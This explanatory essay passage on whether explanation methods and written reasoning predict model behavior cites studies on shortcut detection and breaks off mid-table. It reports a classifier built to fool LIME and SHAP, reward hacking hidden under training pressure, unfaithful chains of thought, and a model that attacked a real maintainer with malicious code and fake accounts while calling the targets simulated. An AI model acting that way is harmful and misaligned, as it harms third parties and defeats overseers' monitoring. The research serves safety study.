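With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a 92% chance. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together, and for ten pixels it is about 20,000.

Developers don't need a search of that kind for the marker, because pasting the letter onto a few X-rays would settle the question. But they have to think of the marker first, and an attribution score that is unreliable as a measurement may still prompt them to run the experiment.

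### When the developer supplies the explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes how someone could build a classifier that deliberately misleads both methods. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of an input, and these copies often look unlike real data. The deceptive classifier applies a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look like altered copies. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule, even though the classifier uses the biased one for decisions about real people. Some Volkswagen diesel cars similarly used software that reduced emissions when it detected a test.

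A developer could easily hide the pneumonia classifier's reliance on the marker, since an X-ray with gray patches looks nothing like a normal one. Outright fraud may be rare, but a developer can also mislead the reviewer without bad intent, by trying several of an explanation method's many settings and submitting the most sensible-looking maps.

*SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make explanation methods resistant to this attack. A reviewer can also protect against it by running the actual model on cases and edits that the developer didn't choose. Realistic edits, such as a letter carefully pasted onto a healthy patient's X-ray, are best because a hidden detector would have trouble distinguishing them from real input. A reviewer who has only heat maps can't run these tests, even if the developer is honest.

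### Methods that disagree

A reviewer could also run several methods and check whether they agree, but they often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the paper's online study, people either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

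Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. In the last row of the brightness table, the gradient is 0 and the SHAP score is 0.08. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while the SHAP score compares this X-ray with the average one. A reviewer who reads both numbers as "importance" would misinterpret them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because the methods can all miss the same thing. For example, several methods could agree on every validation image for model G and still miss its rule for the new scanner. The paper doesn't claim that agreement is stronger evidence than this, and it treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation.

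### Faithfulness scores on unfamiliar data

Researchers also try to measure faithfulness directly by deleting parts of the input. For text, they take the set of words $R$ that an explanation ranks highest and compare the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$ with and without them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when those words are missing:

$$\max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus R)\big).$$

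Sufficiency measures how well confidence holds up when the model sees only those words:

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\big).$$

Higher scores are better on both measures. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested how distribution shift affects these scores. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify reviews from one source, then computed normalized versions of both scores for five attribution methods on that source and two others. They expected the scores to fall on reviews from the unfamiliar sources, but in many cases the scores rose.

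The classifier trained on Yelp reviews is a clear example. The table shows its accuracy (as an F1 score out of 100) and compares the sufficiency of randomly chosen words with that of the words ranked highest by scaled attention, the best attribution method.

| Tested on | Accuracy | Scaled attention | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
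| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

On single sentences, the classifier became less accurate while its explanations scored higher for faithfulness, but the score for random words rose even more. Random words don't explain anything, so their rise must come from how the classifier responds to missing text. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading and recommend trusting an attribution method on new data only if it beats random selection. Scaled attention always did, but other methods sometimes didn't. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention.

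These experiments used text, so the numbers may not carry over to X-rays. Still, if Hospital C computed a faithfulness score on its own images and got a higher value than A and B did, that alone would be no reason for confidence. The hospital would at least need to compare it with the score for random patches.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested classifiers in which one component picks out some of the words and another classifies the text using only those. In nine of twelve tests on unfamiliar sources, one such design was not significantly less accurate than a similar network that read everything. With these classifiers, it is certain which words the final decision used, but it can be as hard as before to tell why the first component picked them and how the second used them.

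### Reasoning that a language model writes

Many language models now write a long chain of thought before they answer. The same network produces both the text and the answer, so the text may leave out something that affected the answer.

One way to test whether a chain of thought reports what the model computed is to ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint to a particular answer. Researchers keep the cases where adding the hint changed the model's choice to that answer. The hint affected the choice in those cases, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports that in such tests the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

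Other tests don't use a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the final answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

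METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responded to the hint tests in 2025 by arguing that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it should leave more of a trace on a task it can't do without written steps. Some later evidence fits this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark on which monitors had more trouble with a cue that mainly affected the final answer than with a condition that shaped the intermediate steps. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that models can omit key influences from their written reasoning even when they need it for the task. Its experiments cover only harmless behaviors, so they don't settle how often a model would omit a dangerous one.

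Training can make the omissions worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example of reward hacking from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. During a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed about constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

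The run was small and not part of any production model, but a reviewer who counted mentions of hacking in such text would have concluded that hacking was decreasing when it was increasing. If hacking rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

### Stated reasons and conduct

A model's answers about what it should do can also poorly predict what it does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how much the attack depended on that description.

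On long tasks, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the maintainer and the rules or let it continue the task with simulated tools. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after sixteen, it continued the attack in every sample when allowed to proceed. When the researchers also inserted a section that said not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

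If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it attack less often. So the stated reason seems to have been more of a justification than a cause, though the model often kept finding grounds to call the maintainer simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. In many runs, the model attacked without writing anything about possible harm.

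Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap. The researchers had also switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. Some models may have recognized the simulation, which is why the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison. Even so, a reviewer who had asked Mythos 5 about such an attack beforehand and relied on its answer would have predicted its behavior incorrectly.

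### Uses that need only rough faithfulness

Written reasoning can be useful without being complete. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by o3-mini, a newer and stronger model, by reading o3-mini's reasoning during coding tasks. This can work far better than checking only actions and outputs. Even if some hacks leave no trace in the reasoning, monitoring is useful because it can catch others.

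Even roughly faithful explanations can help with forecasts if a model misbehaves often. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it uses one, independently in each case. A reviewer who reads 20 such cases has less than a 1% chance of seeing no mention at all. But if the model never mentions hints of a certain kind, reading more transcripts won't reveal that it uses them. Finding no mentions is reassuring only if omissions are roughly random, and the Google run suggests that training can make them systematic.

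This use may also be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. A reviewer who found one model's reasoning informative would therefore have to check again for its successor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should regularly publish a small set of indicators so outsiders can follow the trend.

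The decline may be avoidable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made written reasoning more useful for predicting a model's behavior, including in models where it had become less informative, and links this improvement to gains in faithfulness. The paper also notes that monitoring can fail when the relevant information is in the text but hard to understand, or when it is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion.

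## Whether explanations reveal that a model relies on shortcuts

Even if explanations can't predict good behavior, they might help predict failures caused by shortcuts. If heat maps for the invented pneumonia classifier kept highlighting the metal letter in the corner, a reviewer could predict that it would perform poorly at Hospital C, where every image has that letter. The explanation would only have to reveal a shortcut that a person with medical knowledge would recognize, without describing the whole model.

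Explanations revealed shortcuts in early demonstrations. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that researchers in such demonstrations often knew or suspected the shortcut beforehand. A reviewer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for, so finding one may be harder than it was in these demonstrations.

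### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, who also led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps, worked with colleagues to test whether explanations reveal shortcuts by planting some in training data. The networks had to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identify a dog's breed. In each task, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class, such as children before puberty.

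To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the artifact $c$, and measured how often its answer switched to the altered class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big].$$

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every artifact and class. They then compared heat maps from the two kinds of network, using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three main comparisons:

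- Known shortcut: the shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern: the shortcut network's map of an untagged image, against a normal network's map of the same image. A high score means that the map would not alert anyone.
- False alarm: a normal network's map of a tagged image, against the shortcut network's map of it. A high score means that a harmless network may look guilty.

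The hand X-rays gave these results:

| Method | Tag, known shortcut | Tag, cause for concern | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When an image contained a tag and the network used it, all four methods highlighted the tag fairly well. None of them worked for the blurred background. On untagged images, three methods produced maps that were only weakly similar for the two networks, so the shortcut did change the maps. But a reviewer with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag. A reviewer of the invented classifier would have this problem if they happened to inspect only Hospital B's images.

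Concept-based explanations had a similar limit. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when researchers supplied that artifact as a concept, but it did poorly with blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, its scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal networks. Software can propose concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

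Training-example ranking worked if the analyst started from a test image that contained the artifact, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. A common measure of the quality of such rankings is the share of top-ranked training images that have the same label as the test image. This share was higher for networks that relied on a shortcut, so anyone who read it as a sign of quality would have preferred the defective networks.

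Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
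|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut models. People who saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without a warning, and people who saw TCAV scores without a warning rated shortcut models one point below normal ones. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided about models that the researchers had built to fail.

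### False alarms

A reviewer who sees a heat map highlight a tag may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. In the dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. This fits the sanity checks, in which its maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

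The similarity index may be unreliable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the known-shortcut measure to invented heat maps of simple shapes. An ideal map scored 1.000, but pure noise still scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities near zero between random images, so the index seems to depend heavily on the images and on how researchers apply it. Its absolute values are therefore weak evidence, but the comparison between 0.71 and 0.76 uses the same index for both kinds of network.

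TCAV did not raise false alarms about the tag in these experiments. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a related problem with heat maps, which often highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artifacts but rarely distinguish what drove a prediction from what merely accompanies the disease in the data.

### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo and colleagues reply that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't find it. They tested this by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that used the artifact and 100 that didn't. The networks had to recognize simple shapes in two artificial datasets. The researchers then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to predict, from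 one explanation, whether the network behind it used the artifact. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Explanation | First dataset (dSprites) | Second dataset (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
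| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier could even succeed on images that contained no artifact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. For heat maps on the second dataset, its accuracy on such images was at least 98% for every artifact, although the maps showed nothing obvious to a person. So part of the failure in the earlier experiments may come from how people read explanations, and better tools might detect some of what people miss.

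A reviewer would have trouble using this method, though. It requires many networks known to use the shortcut and many known not to, all trained for the same task. Anyone who can build 100 networks that rely on a metal letter already suspects the letter and could test for it directly by pasting it onto an X-ray. Cardozo and colleagues call the shortcuts "unknown", but they trained and tested each classifier on the same artifact. Their results don't show whether a classifier trained on many planted shortcuts would recognize a new kind, which is what matters most to a reviewer.

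Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, needed only normal networks for comparison. They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in random seed, and assembled 24 others with a known peculiarity. For each image, they measured how far a network's visualization was from those of the normal networks, and divided this by the average distance between the normal networks' visualizations. A visualization method counted as detecting a peculiar network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than every normal network's.

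Ten of the 24 networks had stark defects, caused for example by training on very noisy images, and most of these networks did noticeably worse on ordinary validation images. The other 14 had subtler defects. Six had a backdoor, a planted trigger that makes a network misclassify any image containing it. Four had trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner, three had trained without any images of a certain class, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many defects each method detected.

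| Method | Stark defects (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Caricatures are synthetic pictures of what a layer of the network responds to in an image. Guided GradCAM multiplies together the maps from two other methods in the table. The methods did best on defects that an accuracy test would usually have caught. Integrated gradients detected all four networks that had learned from printed numbers, even though the 50 test images contained none. This supports Cardozo and colleagues' claim about hidden traces. But the same method missed five of the six backdoors, and someone who doesn't know what the defect is can't know which method to choose.

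Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the visualizations were most unusual for the images on which a network behaved unusually. The four heat-map methods nearly always picked out images with a backdoor trigger. But across all methods and subtle defects, 54% of the results were indistinguishable from chance.

The researchers designed these tests to be easy. Real models differ in much more than their random seed, so the variation among normal models would make abnormal ones harder to detect. The researchers also supplied the unusual images, which a reviewer would have to think of without help. For a large new model, there may be no set of normal models to compare it with.

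### Shortcuts that heat maps did expose

Heat maps have nevertheless revealed shortcuts that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older type of image classifier that did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its heat maps for horses were brightest in the lower left corner, over a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which had gone unnoticed even though the dataset was widely used. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier became much less sure that they showed horses. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network tested for comparison.

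Test accuracy could not reveal this shortcut because the test photographs had the same tags. The shortcut was also relatively easy to find by eye because the tag was visible and far from the horse. Someone who looked at ten random horse pictures had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one tag. The rare pacemakers in the earlier example would be much harder to find.

The neural network also relied on a shortcut, recognizing airplanes by the padding at the borders of their photographs. The researchers had added the padding because the network accepted only square images, and for airplanes it was mostly plain blue sky. People had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. The researchers found it using a program called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heat maps for a whole class and groups those with similar patterns. A person then only had to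 look at a few groups and ask why one of them was bright at the borders. Changing the padding changed the network's output, which confirmed that the network was using it. SpRAy avoids the problem of inspecting too few images, but it can only group patterns that the available images produce.

In the best-known medical case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 classifier that many groups had proposed early in the pandemic (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their main dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

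The classifiers were highly accurate on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, so a perfect classifier that lost half of its advantage over guessing would fall to 0.75. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only against cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

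Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers looked for shortcuts after external data showed that the classifiers failed. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, the image edges, the shoulders and the letters that mark left and right. As a further check, the researchers trained a generative network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look positive, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs but also added and removed markers.

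These explanations pointed to possible shortcuts, which DeGrave and colleagues tested by editing the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative one about a millionfold. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the odds at least as much. Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

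The explanations also drew attention to patients' positions, a possible shortcut that the external test could not reveal. Positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a classifier that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. They did not measure the contribution of position directly, so the size of that share is uncertain. But the example shows that a model can pass an external test partly by using a shortcut, and that heat maps can give people a reason to check for one. The researchers go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

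### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Many people conclude from such cases that a worrying explanation can refute a claim of safety, although a reassuring one cannot confirm it. They reason that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of consistent examples proves it. But a worrying explanation is a counterexample only if it correctly describes what the model does. If heat maps highlight tags that the model ignores, a highlighted tag does not establish that the model relies on it.

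Inspection works like a medical test in this respect. Suppose that 20% of models use a shortcut, and that reviewers who read explanations catch 60% of them but wrongly flag 30% of the rest. These rates are invented. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Result | Uses a shortcut | Uses none | Probability of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Clean | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |

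An alarm raises the probability that a model relies on a shortcut from 20% to 33%, so two of every three flagged models do not rely on one. A clean result lowers the probability to 12.5%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a shortcut by $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and a clean result divides them by $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$, so the two results are almost equally informative and neither is conclusive.

The common view is correct if false alarms are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 30%, an alarm would mean a 94% chance of a shortcut. A clean result would still leave about a 9% chance of one, because that figure depends mostly on how many shortcuts reviewers miss. A catch rate of 60% may also be too high an estimate for subtle defects. In Denain and Steinhardt's tests, which included normal networks for comparison, the five methods detected between 29% and 50% of the 14 subtle cases.

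Repeating the inspection would help only if the errors were independent. Six independent inspections that found no shortcut would bring the probability of one below 1%. But six reviewers who read heat maps of the same images would probably all miss a blurred background, so their agreement would add little evidence.

### Naming the shortcut first

A reviewer who already suspects that a model relies on the metal letter can test this by pasting the letter onto healthy patients' X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test, their spurious score, to decide which networks counted as relying on a shortcut.

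Suppose that half of the models with a shortcut use the marker, and that pasting catches 95% of the models that use it but wrongly flags 2% of all other models. Of 1,000 models, the test would then flag 95 of the 100 that use the marker and 18 of the 900 that don't, so a flagged model would have an 84% chance of using it. Of the 887 models that pass, 5 would use the marker, or about 0.6%.

This nearly settles whether a model relies on the marker, whether it passes or fails, so a reassuring result can confirm a claim if the claim is narrow enough. Passing is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that the model uses no shortcut at all. Of the 887 models that pass, 98 rely on some other shortcut. The total probability that a passing model uses any shortcut, including the marker, is about 11.6%, barely lower than the 12.5% after a clean set of heat maps.

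Heat maps can still help identify what to paste. If an alarm has raised the probability that the classifier uses the marker to 33%, a positive pasting test would raise it to about 96% and a negative one would lower it to about 2.5%, provided the two tests err independently. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined heat maps first and then moved the source tag to the Ferrari.

More recent work on medical images relies heavily on such interventions. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real, normal chest X-ray. Researchers removed altered images that radiologists considered unrealistic, then measured how existing classifiers' scores changed for each of several diseases. If adding one disease raises the score for another by more than the radiologists' readings of the altered images justify, the classifier may be using the first disease as a shortcut to the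 second. The researchers used saliency maps only afterwards, to check that the added disease caused the change.

Researchers can also check a dataset for a specific shortcut before training a diagnostic model on it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers built networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a "detective" can separate COVID-19 X-rays from others, a diagnostic model could exploit the same property. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks were built to detect. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in the internal features of medical imaging models, gives another reason to search early. Developers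 now build many diagnostic tools on the same large pretrained models, so one shortcut can spread to all of them.

Hiding part of the image requires a less specific guess about what the shortcut is. If a classifier still detects a lung disease when the lungs are covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports that such masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina, accuracy under masking gave no sign of a shortcut. But the study also found that an explanation may highlight the correct part of the eye while the model uses the wrong feature within it. To expose that, a tester would have to change only one feature in that region, which again requires a guess about what the feature is.

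## Whether explanations predict behavior on unseen inputs

A reviewer might want to foresee more than whether a model relies on a shortcut. A more general test of an explanation is simulatability, which is how much it helps a person or program predict the model's output on new inputs. Researchers measure it by comparing predictions made with and without explanations, so they don't need to know what a correct explanation looks like.

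### Predicting a language model's answers

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is such a test for language models, with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, flattery and power-seeking. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a predictor has to extrapolate. The questions also have no objectively correct answer. If they were calculus problems, a predictor could predict a competent model's answers by solving them, and an explanation that only taught calculus would seem to explain the model.

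GPT-4 made the predictions. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions and how likely the studied model was to answer yes to each. In most conditions it also received an explanation for each of those ten answers, but it never received one for the test question. Similarly, a reviewer assessing a device before it goes on sale has explanations for validation images but not for the images the device will process later.

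If the model's actual probability of answering yes is $y$ and the predicted one is $\tilde y$, the error is

$$y \log\frac{y}{\tilde y} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde y}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 70% when the actual figure is 90% scores about 0.12. The table gives the average error for the two models studied.

| What GPT-4 saw | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
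|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Answers and contrasting cases | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Answers and the model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answers and the words with most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Answers and integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved predictions of the models' answers. Contrasting cases, which were similar questions that the model answered differently, reduced the error in predicting Flan-Alpaca's answers on flattery from 0.19 to 0.15. But Vicuna's own reasons for its answers raised the error in predicting them on one topic from 0.12 to 0.27.

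One possible reason for this result is that GPT-4 couldn't use explanations. To check, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula of five variables and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague description of each variable's influence reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of something simple. Ten people also made predictions for five of the topics, and no kind of explanation clearly helped them overall either, though some helped with hiring decisions.

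Both models are very small by current standards, and newer results conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own answers, and a separate model used each explanation to predict the original model's answer to a related question. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on five predictors, the strongest of which was Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and found no improvement. Training the models to explain themselves made their explanations useful to weak predictors but harmful to strong ones. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these were often wrong.

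The results may differ because of the questions used. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* illustrates its method with a dataset on heart disease, while *Would this change your answer?* examined unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. A reviewer most needs to foresee mistakes, so its negative result seems more relevant to approval. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that explanations can't add much when the predictor already does well without them, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are poor.

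### Attributions against ten labeled examples

A developer can also predict how a model will do in a new setting by testing it on a few labeled examples from that setting. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, compared this method with feature attribution. They took several language models that did about equally well on familiar data and tried to rank them by performance on unfamiliar data, using only ten examples of it.

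In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence implies another. Many models learn to say yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. That rule fails for "The nurse knew the doctor saw the patient", which doesn't imply "The nurse knew the doctor". Singhal and colleagues reasoned that a model using this rule should have high attribution scores on the shared words, so they added up those scores and predicted that the models with the highest totals would do worst on sentences like these.

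The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models were versions of one network, most of which had received some training on the unfamiliar data. In the "swapped words" task, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing when two words have traded places. The "embedded clause" task tests whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies every clause in it.

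| Ranking method | Swapped words | Shared words | Embedded clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Best attribution total designed for the task | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Best general-purpose attribution total | 74.3% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| Models' own confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |

Attributions did better than the small test by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points, but only when the researchers knew how the new data differed and designed a total for that difference. General-purpose totals did much worse than counting correct answers.

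Attributions were most useful for telling apart models of similar quality. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 98% would both get perfect scores on a ten-example test about half the time, if their errors were independent. In a synthetic task, accuracy on ten examples ranked one such pair correctly only 58% of the time, while an attribution total ranked it correctly every time.

Comparing networks with different architectures was harder. Attributions often consistently ranked two such networks in the wrong order. In the swapped-words task, one total ranked one pair correctly in none of the trials and another pair correctly in 99.6% of them. Several totals still did better on average than the ten-example test, but with only three pairs per dataset, that could easily be luck.

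Singhal and colleagues also computed the attributions on the ten new examples, not on validation data. To use their method for the invented pneumonia classifier, someone would need X-rays from Hospital C and a correct guess about the marker. Ten X-rays would also be too few to test the classifier directly at Hospital C. If 5% of its patients have pneumonia, there is a 60% chance that ten random X-rays include no case of it. Either method only ranks models, so the best of several could still be too inaccurate to use.

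### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions closer to the kind a reviewer wants to make. They examined networks only on data similar to the training data, then predicted how those networks would behave on a kind of input absent from training.

They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule labels a string true if the totals match:

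$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that no bracket close before it has opened:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

In the training and validation data, every string satisfied both rules or neither. The new test contained 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

| String | $o(j) - c(j)$ after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appeared |
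|---|---|---|---|---|
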